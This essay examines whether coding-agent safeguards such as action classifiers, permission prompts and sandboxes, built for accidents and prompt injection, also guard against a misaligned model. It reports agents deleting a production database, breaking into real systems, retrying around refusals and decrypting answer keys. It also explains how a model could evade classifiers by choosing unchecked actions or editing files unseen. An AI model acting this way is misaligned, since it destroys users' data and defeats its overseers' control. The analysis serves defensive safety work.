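# When agent safeguards built for accidents and prompt injection are taken as protection against a misaligned model

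## The safeguards, and the different reasons an agent may do harm

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call web services on a user's behalf. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this on developers' own machines, often with the developer's access rights, so a wrong action can destroy real data. Companies therefore add safeguards that limit what the agent can reach or check its actions before they happen. Engineers designed and tested most of these safeguards for accidents and outside attackers. A safeguard that works against those may not work against a model that pursues its own goals, but users and AI companies sometimes assume it does.

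### One deletion, four causes

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, the agent encountered a credential mismatch during routine work in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. Without stopping to ask, it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that held both the database and its backups, so one request erased both, as TechSpot reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

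Why it did so is less clear. The AI-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a mistake that followed from a misread task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same deletion as a case of an agent doing more than anyone had authorised.

A simpler version shows why that disagreement matters. A developer asks an agent to get some failing tests running again, and the agent runs a command that deletes a database several other teams also use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting where a model replaces most requests for the user's approval. It lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of the four could explain this command.

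The agent may be overeager. It understands what the developer wants, sees that bad records in the database are breaking the tests, and clears the database. Qu and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation rather than skill, since the tests may well pass afterwards. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its harmless tasks. Its designers built the scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the figure does not estimate how often it occurs in everyday use.

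The agent may instead have mistaken the shared database for a disposable test copy. In that case, it would not have sent the command if it had identified the database correctly.

The agent may also delete the database because of prompt injection, meaning that it read a file in which a stranger had planted an instruction to do so, and it followed the stranger instead of the developer.

The remaining possibility is that the model is misaligned in the strict sense, meaning that it pursues its own goal against the wishes of the people it works for. For example, the database might hold records of what the agent did last week, and the model might be trying to delete them.

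The command is identical in every case, but what happens after it is blocked depends on why the agent issued it. The agent that mistook the database for a test copy learns from the refusal that it was wrong, and has no reason to try again. The overeager agent still has failing tests, so it looks for another way to fix them, which may be harmless, such as repairing a copy, or as unauthorised as the first. The injected agent still has the stranger's text in its context and may follow whatever that text suggests next. The misaligned model still has its goal, and has now learned that one of the safeguards blocks this command. It could wait, or it could reach the same end by steps that look like routine maintenance.

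The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a similar example, a model that deletes the code monitoring it, to show how the choice of safeguard depends on why the model acted. A crude filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was merely confused. But a model that meant to subvert its overseers will work around the filter, so the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

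### Threat models

Security engineers record such distinctions in a threat model, which specifies the causes of harm a safeguard should stop, the assumptions under which it should stop them, and the causes it leaves out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* contains a short one. The company's security team names indirect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in content the agent reads, as the primary threat and picks its controls accordingly. The team explicitly leaves aside risks from inaccurate output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

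The causes of harm belong in a threat model because different causes call for different defences. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) sort the risks of advanced AI by cause in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. When a system causes harm without realising it, there is no adversary, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well as it does for human error. When a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, they treat it as an adversary and model the defence on computer security, where the defender plans for an untrusted insider.

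### What each safeguard does, and when

Four safeguards do most of the work, and they act at different moments in the life of a command.

A permission prompt lets the user stop a command before it runs. The agent shows the action it proposes and waits for a yes or no. This was Claude Code's basic defence at launch, when the agent could read files freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. In the database case, the prompt would show a delete command and a name, and the user would have to know that other teams depend on that name. The user also has to pay attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and looked less closely as they saw more of them.

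An action classifier acts at the same moment, but a model takes the human approver's place. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. File reads and edits inside the project folder go through without a check, while shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If a developer asked only for working tests, the classifier should block the agent from deleting a database, because the developer did not authorise that.

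After a refusal, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer path, not to work around the block. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in a human. If no human is present, the session ends. Unlike the instruction, this limit on refusals doesn't rely on the agent's good faith.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar safeguard with a narrower scope. In *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent judges only actions that require the main agent to cross the sandbox boundary. If the reviewer refuses an action, the main agent must likewise find a safer path or ask the user.

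A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach once a command is running. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and any process they start, which by default can write only to the project folder and a temporary directory. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, the agent's file-editing tools and its local connectors to other software run outside this boundary. A virtual machine, which simulates a whole separate computer, can enclose everything, including these tools and connectors. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the same division of roles for Codex, with a sandbox limiting what the agent can touch and an approval policy determining when it must stop and ask.

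Egress control restricts where an agent's network traffic may go, and it is enforced outside the model. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic only to approved domains. By default the proxy checks the destination's name but does not inspect encrypted contents. The permission that lets an agent check on a server through a hosting company's interface may therefore also let it delete one. Anthropic learned of a similar problem when an outside researcher showed that planted instructions could make an agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own domain, which has to be approved. The company now suggests thinking of each approved domain as permission for everything the agent can do there.

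According to Anthropic's guide to isolation, permission settings determine whether an action runs, and isolation restricts what the action can access once it is running. The classifier is therefore "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". A hard boundary is a limit enforced outside the model that makes an action impossible, whereas prompts and classifiers only make a harmful action less likely.

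Ordinary work leads users to make exceptions to hard boundaries, as with databases. Most database programs open their own network connections and ignore the proxy, so they cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox. This blocks the deletion, but also every legitimate query. Anthropic's documentation suggests exempting the script that needs the database, preferably with a rule that asks the user to approve each run. The script then runs with the user's full access, with the permission prompt as the only remaining safeguard, and the agent can edit the script if it is in the project folder.

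### Recklessness

The four causes leave out recklessness, which became important in 2026 and means that an agent keeps pursuing its assigned task even when that could cause harm. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names recklessness as one of two alignment failures behind the incidents the company knew of at the time. The other was motivated reasoning, by which the models explained away signs that the systems were real.

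A reckless agent in the database example sees signs that other teams are using the database and deletes it anyway to make the tests pass. This is worse than an honest mistake because the agent saw the warning signs. There is no sharp line between reckless and overeager behaviour, which differ mostly in how much danger the agent is willing to disregard. The reckless agent still has no goal of its own. In its later assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence, but still judged the behaviour misaligned.

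Whether recklessness counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, which would include much recklessness. The strict definition excludes it because it requires an independent goal. It is also hard to establish whether a model acted knowingly. Anthropic took the tool outputs from the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and showed them one at a time to separate copies of that model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of this in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It was able to tell that the systems were real, but it may not have known at the time. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had withdrawn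 that view.

A reckless agent is also hard to classify, because its goal places it with the accidents but it can respond to a block as an adversary would. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts to see how the models would respond to auto mode's refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried to get around the refusal, though only with simple variations on the blocked action. Anthropic ran too few of these replays to give precise rates.

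METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, plots incidents on two scales in its *Progress Report* (2026) instead of assigning each to a single category. One scale covers how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and the other covers what it did to avoid detection. This is probably the better practice for real incidents, because an action alone seldom reveals its cause. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on how to investigate such cases, starts from the same difficulty, which is that confusion can produce an action that looks like malice.

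### Three errors

Someone who says "the agent runs in a sandbox, so a misaligned model is no worry" may be making any of three errors.

One mistake is to believe that a tool was designed for a threat its makers did not have in mind. Readers of NVIDIA's guidance can make this mistake if they read only the list of controls and skip the sentence about scope. The controls are sensible, but NVIDIA chose them for a set of attacks that does not include an agent deleting a database with credentials its task properly required.

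Another error is to treat a test score for one threat as a score for another. Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. Neither number estimates how often a safeguard would stop a model that was choosing its actions to get past it. Qu and colleagues point out that injection tests cannot detect overeager behaviour, because those tests need an attacker's input. They also found that scores for a single threat can change with the wording of the prompt. When they removed a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks.

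The last error is to take an absence of incidents as proof of protection. Anthropic wrote of models with goals of their own, "We don't currently see this in practice", and METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These observations are evidence about how often models try, but if none has tried, they reveal almost nothing about how the safeguards would perform when one did. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan, over roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January 2026 that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. A far wider scan then found no further case of similar severity, which is better evidence, but the company's pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this serious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a capable misaligned model would tend to act where it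 could plausibly deny intent, so its actions might look like honest mistakes in the records.

The counterargument is that an effective safeguard will block the deletion whatever its cause. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode's classifier, which it tuned to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. The argument is strongest for hard boundaries, because credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

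## What the makers say their tools protect against

Anthropic argues in only a few sentences of its March 2026 engineering post that auto mode works whatever causes a harmful action. Those sentences can be read as a modest claim or a stronger one, and the rest of the post supports only the modest one.

### Auto mode and the misaligned model

After listing a misaligned model as one of four causes of dangerous actions, Anthropic writes that it has not yet met such a model in real use and that it tests each new release for the problem. On a modest reading, this means that as of March 2026, staff had not caught a model pursuing a goal of its own. The tests are evaluations of Anthropic's models, a separate safeguard from the classifier, so the sentence does not show that auto mode protects against misaligned models, though some readers will take it that way. The statement also depends on the strict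 definition of misalignment. Anthropic used the word more broadly in September, when it judged the four break-ins misaligned, and anyone who does the same can no longer rely on the March statement.

Anthropic then writes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Staff tuned the classifier to accidents, but "the defense applies regardless of which threat produced the action". This is right for any single command, since two agents that send the same command in the same context should get the same verdict, whatever their motives. But the classifier may stop a smaller share of harmful commands from a misaligned model than from an overeager agent. An overeager agent sends whatever command it thinks will finish the task, while a misaligned model can choose among commands and has reason to choose one that the classifier will allow.

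Later in the post, Anthropic claims more cautiously that because the classifier ignores the agent's stated reasons, it can stop a misaligned model that hides its reasoning, provided that the action itself "trips a block rule". If the actions look harmless but the model's written reasoning reveals its intent, Anthropic expects chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads that reasoning, to catch it. The company calls the two methods complementary. Neither would catch a model that hides its reasoning and keeps its actions looking harmless.

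How far this protection goes depends on the classifier's block rules. Auto mode launched with more than twenty, and several would hinder a misaligned model because they bar an agent from disabling logging, changing its own permission settings or installing a way to get back into the machine later. However, file edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier, because people can review them afterwards through version control, the system that records changes to code. This exemption is sensible for an overeager agent, but a model that wanted to plant a security flaw in the software it was writing could do so entirely through such edits, and a human reviewer would have to spot the flaw.

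Anthropic tested the classifier on the kinds of cases it was tuned for: ordinary internal traffic, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Many of the synthetic attempts were disguised, and these are the closest thing in the post to a test against a hostile agent. Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise switch off every permission check, and warned that it was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

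### The Cowork virtual machine

In May 2026, Anthropic made a more direct claim about misalignment when it presented a different kind of safeguard, a virtual machine, as protection in case Claude should one day "behave in a misaligned manner". Anthropic ran the first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, inside the virtual machine because the typical user cannot be expected to judge shell commands. The agent could see a folder the user had selected and a settings folder but nothing else on the computer, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

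This claim is better founded than the one about auto mode, because a virtual machine can confine the agent without detecting harmful actions. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agent could still damage anything in the shared folder, and that the confinement holds only until the user adds connectors.

The meaning of "misaligned" is less clear here. In the same post, Anthropic sorts risks by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. It defines model misbehaviour as a harmful action that no one asked for, so honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and misalignment all fall into one category. Its examples are models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identified a benchmark to decrypt its answer key. All were working on an assigned task. Combining these causes matters little for a virtual machine,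 since the boundary is the same for all of them. It is more misleading for a classifier, because a misaligned model could try to fool it.

Anthropic later moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Only the code that the agent runs stayed inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. But the sentence about misalignment describes the first version, in which no component was authorized to grant an exception. Engineers also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. The connectors now run on the user's computer like any other installed software, so a misaligned model could use whatever access they have.

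Isolation also made the agent harder to watch, because companies' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Logs may be enough to explain an accident, but they are less useful against a model that is trying to avoid notice, because it may do damage before anyone reads them.

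### OpenAI's exclusion of scheming

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) warns that Auto-review, OpenAI's action classifier, "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". A scheming model strategically hides its intentions while it pursues a goal of its own. It could write a request that looks harmless, or it could act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven.

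OpenAI's threat model leaves out a model that conceals what it is trying to do, but it does include some reckless persistence by agents that push against the reviewer to complete their tasks. Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent optimised to complete a task comes under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the agent after repeated refusals.

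Anthropic lists a misaligned model among the threats auto mode's defence applies to, while OpenAI lists scheming among the things Auto-review does not address. The tools differ less than these lists suggest. Auto mode's classifier checks most shell commands, so unseen actions are a smaller problem for it than for Auto-review, but harmless-looking requests are a problem for both. A reader who compared the tools by these lists would credit auto mode with protection that Anthropic has not demonstrated.

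People who use Codex are unlikely to come across OpenAI's exclusion. At the end of the Auto-review user guide, OpenAI notes that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary and can make mistakes, "especially in adversarial or unusual contexts". Most readers will probably take "adversarial" to mean an outside attacker. The guide then links to the research post for its "rationale and published evaluation results", without indicating that the post also rules out a use of the tool. On the broader page about Codex approvals and security, OpenAI warns about prompt injection, malicious projects and hostile DNS (false answers from the system that translates website names into network addresses), but does not mention misalignment.

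OpenAI combines Auto-review with other safeguards in its own use of Codex. The configuration it describes also requires the agent to stay in a sandbox. A managed network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### What Claude Code's documentation covers

Anthropic mostly leaves the misaligned model out of its user documentation too. In the "Threat model" section of its secure deployment guide, Anthropic attributes unintended actions to prompt injection or "model error". "Model error" could cover a model with its own goal, but few administrators would read it that way, and the example that follows is a malicious file. On Claude Code's general security page, Anthropic gives prompt injection its own section and makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. Auto mode, now the default on the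 Pro, Max and Team plans, removes most of those approvals.

The sandbox documentation became more cautious during 2026. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which launched the sandbox, promised "substantial improvements in both security and productivity". The May 2026 version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, went further and assured users that even if an attacker manipulated the agent through prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". The other dangers it listed were malicious software packages, compromised scripts and social engineering, in which someone tricks the user into running a dangerous command. By October, Anthropic had removed the assurance about prompt injection, and its list of limitations began by stating that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary".

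The October version also contains the best-supported claim in Anthropic's documentation that a safeguard works whatever the cause. Because the operating system enforces the sandbox, the boundary holds "regardless of what the model chose to run". But it holds only for commands run inside the sandbox, which is off by default. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, and in auto mode the classifier decides whether to allow that, so the boundary depends on the classifier's judgement unless someone changes these settings. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox and ignore the agent's requests to leave it.

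Anthropic gives conflicting advice about whether auto mode needs a sandbox. In a footnote to the May post, Anthropic calls auto mode one layer of defence "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", but in the main text it says auto mode is designed for situations where a sandbox or similar barrier is unavailable. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the isolation needed for hands-off work in auto mode as "None" in a table of common setups, and adds that a sandbox or container provides defence in depth. In its guide to isolation, Anthropic also says that isolation is optional in auto mode, but warns that the built-in sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs.

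This advice is easier to reconcile if the user stays nearby and worries only about accidents and injected instructions. Whether to use a sandbox matters much more if the model is misaligned, because without one, the classifier is almost the only thing keeping the agent from everything the user's account can reach.

The permission-mode page lists rules that would hinder a misaligned model, though Anthropic does not present them that way. By default, the classifier blocks an agent that tries to alter Claude Code's session transcripts, approve its own proposed code changes or launch another agent that runs without approval or a sandbox. It also blocks an agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's interface, which Anthropic says the classifier treats as an attempt to change the agent's permissions or oversight. An overeager agent might do any of these things to get past an obstacle, as might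 a misaligned model trying to escape supervision. These rules support the argument that a block works whatever caused the action, but they cover only tactics that Anthropic's staff anticipated.

Anthropic has also changed what happens after a refusal. In March, repeated refusals ended a session if no human was present. By September, Anthropic documented that the agent keeps working after an action is blocked, so a persistent agent can keep trying alternatives. But in most sessions the agent now receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation, which gives it less help in finding a way around the rule.

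### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it presented the mode as a safer alternative to the setting that skips permission checks, but warned that the classifier might still allow some risky actions, for example when the user's intent was ambiguous or Claude knew too little about its environment. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. An update on 22 October extended this to most Claude apps on the same plans, with Enterprise customers to follow later.

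Between March and August, Anthropic changed what it compared auto mode with. In March, it compared auto mode mainly with having no checks, and conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviewed every action. In August, it compared auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and reported that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Both claims can be true, because the average user does not review carefully. But the new default also applies to careful users who never chose a setting, and the March warning still holds for them. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

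In the August announcement, Anthropic does not name a misaligned model as a cause of harm. It comes closest when it describes tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. One of the three datasets covered "safety-related threats", which Anthropic does not explain further. Anthropic describes the attacks as "more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted". Some of them may well resemble what a misaligned model would do, which would make the results relevant to this threat. But the comparison with Claude is a claim about the model's own tendencies, which a test of the classifier cannot establish.

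Anthropic's staff have spoken more confidently than its technical pages. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts a public conversation with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic. Willison asked how the company ran Claude Code safely given the threat of prompt injection. Wu replied that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and said that for the main risks that concerned them, such as prompt injection and data theft, auto mode was far safer than the average human reviewer. Shihipar wrote on Twitter after the August announcement that it should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". "Lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

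Since the question was about prompt injection, "every attack" most naturally means attacks by outsiders. Neither remark is a claim that auto mode stops a misaligned model, but someone who heard Wu's without the question could easily take it as one. Willison was not convinced even about attacks by outsiders, and asked for more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package whose test instructions tell the agent to first fetch files using a second package that steals data. He did not see how any version of auto mode could prevent that.

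Willison's list of safety problems contains accidental damage and prompt injection, but not a misaligned model. He favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This would also help against a misaligned model, because the restriction does not depend on why an agent misbehaves.

The table compares the companies' main texts, all from 2026.

| Text | Threats named | Stated limits, and where they appear | Misaligned model mentioned? |
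|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, auto mode engineering post, March | Overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, misaligned model | No replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems (results) | Yes, as a threat the defence applies to |
| Anthropic, containment post, May | User misuse, model misbehaviour, external attackers | Agent can damage the shared folder; connectors extend its reach (Cowork section) | Yes, as a reason for the virtual machine |
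| Anthropic, announcement of the new default, August | Dangerous commands, unintended harm, prompt injection | Does not eliminate risk (near the end) | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Code security page, August | Mainly prompt injection | No system is immune to all attacks (after the advice on untrusted content) | No |
| Anthropic, permission-mode page, September | Actions beyond the request, unrecognised infrastructure, hostile content | No guarantee of safety (warning box) | No |
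| Anthropic, sandbox documentation, October | Data theft, agents or commands that widen their own access | Not a complete isolation boundary (near the end) | No |
| Anthropic, secure deployment guide, November | Prompt injection, model error | Limits of each isolation method (under each method) | No |
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review research post, April | Overeager behaviour, prompt injection | Scheming; no guarantee of security (notes of caution) | Yes, as an exclusion |
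| OpenAI, Auto-review user guide, May | Data theft, credential probing, weakened security, destructive actions | Reviews only boundary crossings; can make mistakes (at the end) | No |
| OpenAI, Codex approvals and security page, June | Prompt injection, malicious projects, hostile DNS | Containers do not prevent every attack (container section) | No |

Three of the ten texts mention a misaligned model, and all three are posts about engineering or research. None of the user documentation does.

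### What users see on the screen

The products themselves show even less about what the safeguards protect against. The first time Claude Code starts a session in auto mode by default, it displays a notice that links to the permission-mode page. After that, the status bar shows "auto mode on". According to Anthropic's documentation, users can also switch to auto mode from the permission prompt for a shell command, or with a keyboard shortcut that requires no confirmation. Anthropic is more cautious with the mode that skips permission checks altogether, and first asks users to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

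To find Anthropic's four causes, a user has to follow the notice to the documentation, open a collapsed section on how the classifier evaluates actions, and follow a link to the engineering post. The Codex app labels each reviewed request with a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and OpenAI says it may also add a risk level and an assessment of whether the user authorised the action. These labels help the user understand one decision, but they do not identify the threats the reviewer was never meant to stop.

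Anthropic's October update had more room than a status bar to describe a threat model, but it told users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked" without mentioning that the check can fail. The warning about remaining risk is still on the page, at the end of the much longer August text.

A toolmaker can exclude a threat in one sentence. OpenAI does this on its security page, where it advises readers to add stronger network controls "if hostile DNS is in scope". A similar sentence about scheming would fit in the Auto-review guide's list of limits, which already includes the reviewer's inability to see what the agent does inside the sandbox.

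## Does protection against accidents carry over to a misaligned model?

Anthropic says auto mode's defence applies whatever caused an action. This is correct for any single action. But a safeguard's published score covers many actions, and the score can change depending on what caused them, even if the safeguard judges each action the same way whatever its cause.

### What a false-negative rate averages over

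Let m(a) be the probability that a safeguard lets a dangerous action a through. Here a includes everything the safeguard sees when it decides, such as the user's messages, so m(a) is the same whatever caused the action.

To measure a false-negative rate, a tester collects dangerous actions and counts how many the safeguard misses. If p(a) is the share of the test set that action a makes up, the expected result r is a weighted average over the set:

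r = Σ p(a) × m(a)

In a test of overeager behaviour, the weights p(a) reflect what overeager agents do. Another cause has its own mix of actions, with weights q(a), so the safeguard's miss rate for that cause is Σ q(a) × m(a). The two rates are guaranteed to match only if the mixes are the same or the safeguard misses every dangerous action equally often.

Suppose the test set includes every action the new cause can produce, and let w(a) = q(a)/p(a), which is how many times as common action a becomes under the new cause. The average of w(a), weighted by p(a), is 1, so the new rate equals r plus the covariance of w(a) and m(a). The rate therefore rises if actions that the safeguard tends to miss become more common, and falls if actions that it tends to catch become more common. If w(a) and m(a) are uncorrelated, the rate stays at r.

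How far a safeguard's miss rate can rise depends on how much the mix of actions changes. If no action becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test set, the new miss rate is at most k times the old one. For a safeguard that misses 17% of the test set, a mix that at most doubles any action's share gives a miss rate of no more than 34%. Once k is close to six, the limit reaches 100% and the test offers no assurance. For a safeguard that misses 0.1%, a sixfold shift could raise the rate only to 0.6%.

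This limit does not help with actions that are missing from the test set. For example, auto mode does not send file edits inside the project folder to its classifier, so m(a) is 1 for any harm an agent does through such an edit, and no score for the classifier's verdicts can reflect that.

### Two safeguards with the same score

In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode's classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions. Two very different safeguards could have that miss rate. For simplicity, this example assumes that overeager agents take 100 kinds of dangerous action, all equally often. An "even" safeguard misses each dangerous action with probability 0.17, independently every time. A "patchy" safeguard always misses 17 of the kinds and catches the other 83 every time.

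The table gives the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through.

| What the agent does | Even safeguard | Patchy safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| One action of a random kind | 17% | 17% |
| Three actions, each of a random kind | 43% | 43% |
| One random action, repeated three times | 43% | 17% |
| Three actions, all among the 17 missed kinds | 43% | 100% |
| Three actions, all among the other 83 kinds | 43% | 0% |

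The even safeguard catches each action with probability 0.83, so the chance that it misses at least one of three is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Allowing the agent three random actions does not help a tester tell the two safeguards apart, but repeating one action does, because the patchy safeguard gives the same result every time.

The patchy safeguard never refuses a misaligned model whose actions all fall among the 17 missed kinds, so no limit on refusals can stop that model. With an even safeguard, an agent attempting only dangerous actions would have a 43% chance of getting one through before auto mode's original limit of three refusals in a row stopped it.

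The last row shows that a safeguard can also work better against a misaligned model than against accidents. Auto mode has rules that block disabling logs and changing permission settings, so a misaligned model that directly attempted either might be more likely to be stopped than an overeager agent.

Real safeguards probably lie somewhere between the two, but some evidence suggests that their misses cluster. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The employee had typed the request, so defences designed to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect.

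The 96% result shows that a defence can fail almost every time on one kind of request. It is not a general miss rate for Claude or for the classifier, because the exercise tested one prompt, a month before auto mode launched. The result also applies only partly to a misaligned model, which would usually do something the user had not asked for. A classifier could in principle notice that, unless the assigned task authorised the harmful step.

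In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from roughly 0.1% for a single attempt to 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 10% of the time. The observed rate may be lower only because of rounding, but it would also be lower if some targets were fairly easy to attack and others almost never failed.

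### Random failure and intelligent opponents

Engineers have long separated safety, which mostly deals with failures that nobody chose, from security, which deals with people who look for the weakest point. If a cellar has two pumps that each break down on one day in a thousand, and the breakdowns are independent, both fail together on one day in a million, which may be good enough. That figure doesn't apply when someone wants to flood the cellar, because that person will switch off both pumps on the same day.

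A safety engineer can often accept a small average m(a), but a security engineer has to look at the largest m(a) among the actions an opponent can take, because the opponent may take that action every time.

Some sandboxes for ordinary software protect against buggy or hijacked code but not against code that was malicious from the start. Kelly and Fuh (2025), in *Sandboxing: Foolproof Boundaries vs. Unbounded Foolishness*, build a very strict sandbox for software libraries, the ready-made components that programmers include in their programs. A confined library can read its input, write its output and exit, and the operating system kills it if it tries to do anything else. This makes it hard for a library to do damage if it has a bug or if an attacker hijacks it through malicious input. But Kelly and Fuh warn that the sandbox is not secure against libraries that are "born evil", because such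 a library can act before the sandbox is in place. They exclude that case and design for libraries that start out benign. So the cause of the bad behavior does matter here, even though the sandbox and its rules are the same in both cases.

Some toolmakers state this distinction in their documentation. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) surveys programs that download and install software components, including Homebrew, which Nesbitt helps maintain. Homebrew strengthened its sandbox in its September 2026 release, but told users in the release notes that for one class of outside software "sandboxing mainly limits accidental damage" and that their main protection was still deciding whom to trust. A 2024 security advisory for Nix, another such program, described its sandbox as mainly helping to produce the same result from every build. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI rely on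 many of the same operating-system features as these sandboxes. The features can be strong, but what they protect against depends on what engineers configured them to do.

Prompt injection tests in which attackers adapt reveal more about worst cases than tests built from accidents, because the attacker is an intelligent opponent. But an outside attacker first has to persuade the model, and the 0.1% figure is due in large part to Claude refusing to go along. A misaligned model would need no persuading, so the protection from its own good judgement would be gone, and only the safeguards that work without its cooperation would remain.

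A misaligned model can favour the actions a safeguard misses even if it doesn't know where the gaps are. A model that wants to avoid notice has reason to choose actions that look harmless, and a classifier is most likely to miss those. The model's goal may also happen to require actions the classifier misses, for example if it wants to put a flaw in software that it is already editing. If neither applied and the model had no information about m(a), the covariance would be near zero and the accident score might carry over fairly well.

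Retries have a similar effect even when the agent has no hidden goal. If an overeager or reckless agent responds to each refusal by trying something else, any dangerous action that runs is one the safeguard missed. An agent that tried random kinds of action against the patchy safeguard would need about six attempts on average to get one through. The accident score is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguard stops any persistent agent, and a misaligned model is the agent most likely to both persist and choose actions the safeguard misses.

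### Why the cause drops out for a hard boundary

The averaging problem disappears if m(a) is zero for every action a safeguard covers. An average of zeros is zero whatever the weights, so the defender does not need to know what mix of actions a misaligned model would produce or what its goals would be.

Anthropic's example is a credential that never enters the sandbox. Willison (2026) describes how Deno, a software company, built this into a hosted sandbox. Code inside the sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder instead of the secret key. When the code sends a request to an approved service, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. A badly written script that prints all its settings reveals only the placeholder, and a misaligned model can't find the real key even by searching the whole sandbox.

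Anthropic does something similar in Cowork. The virtual machine receives only a single-session token with narrower powers, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own credentials.

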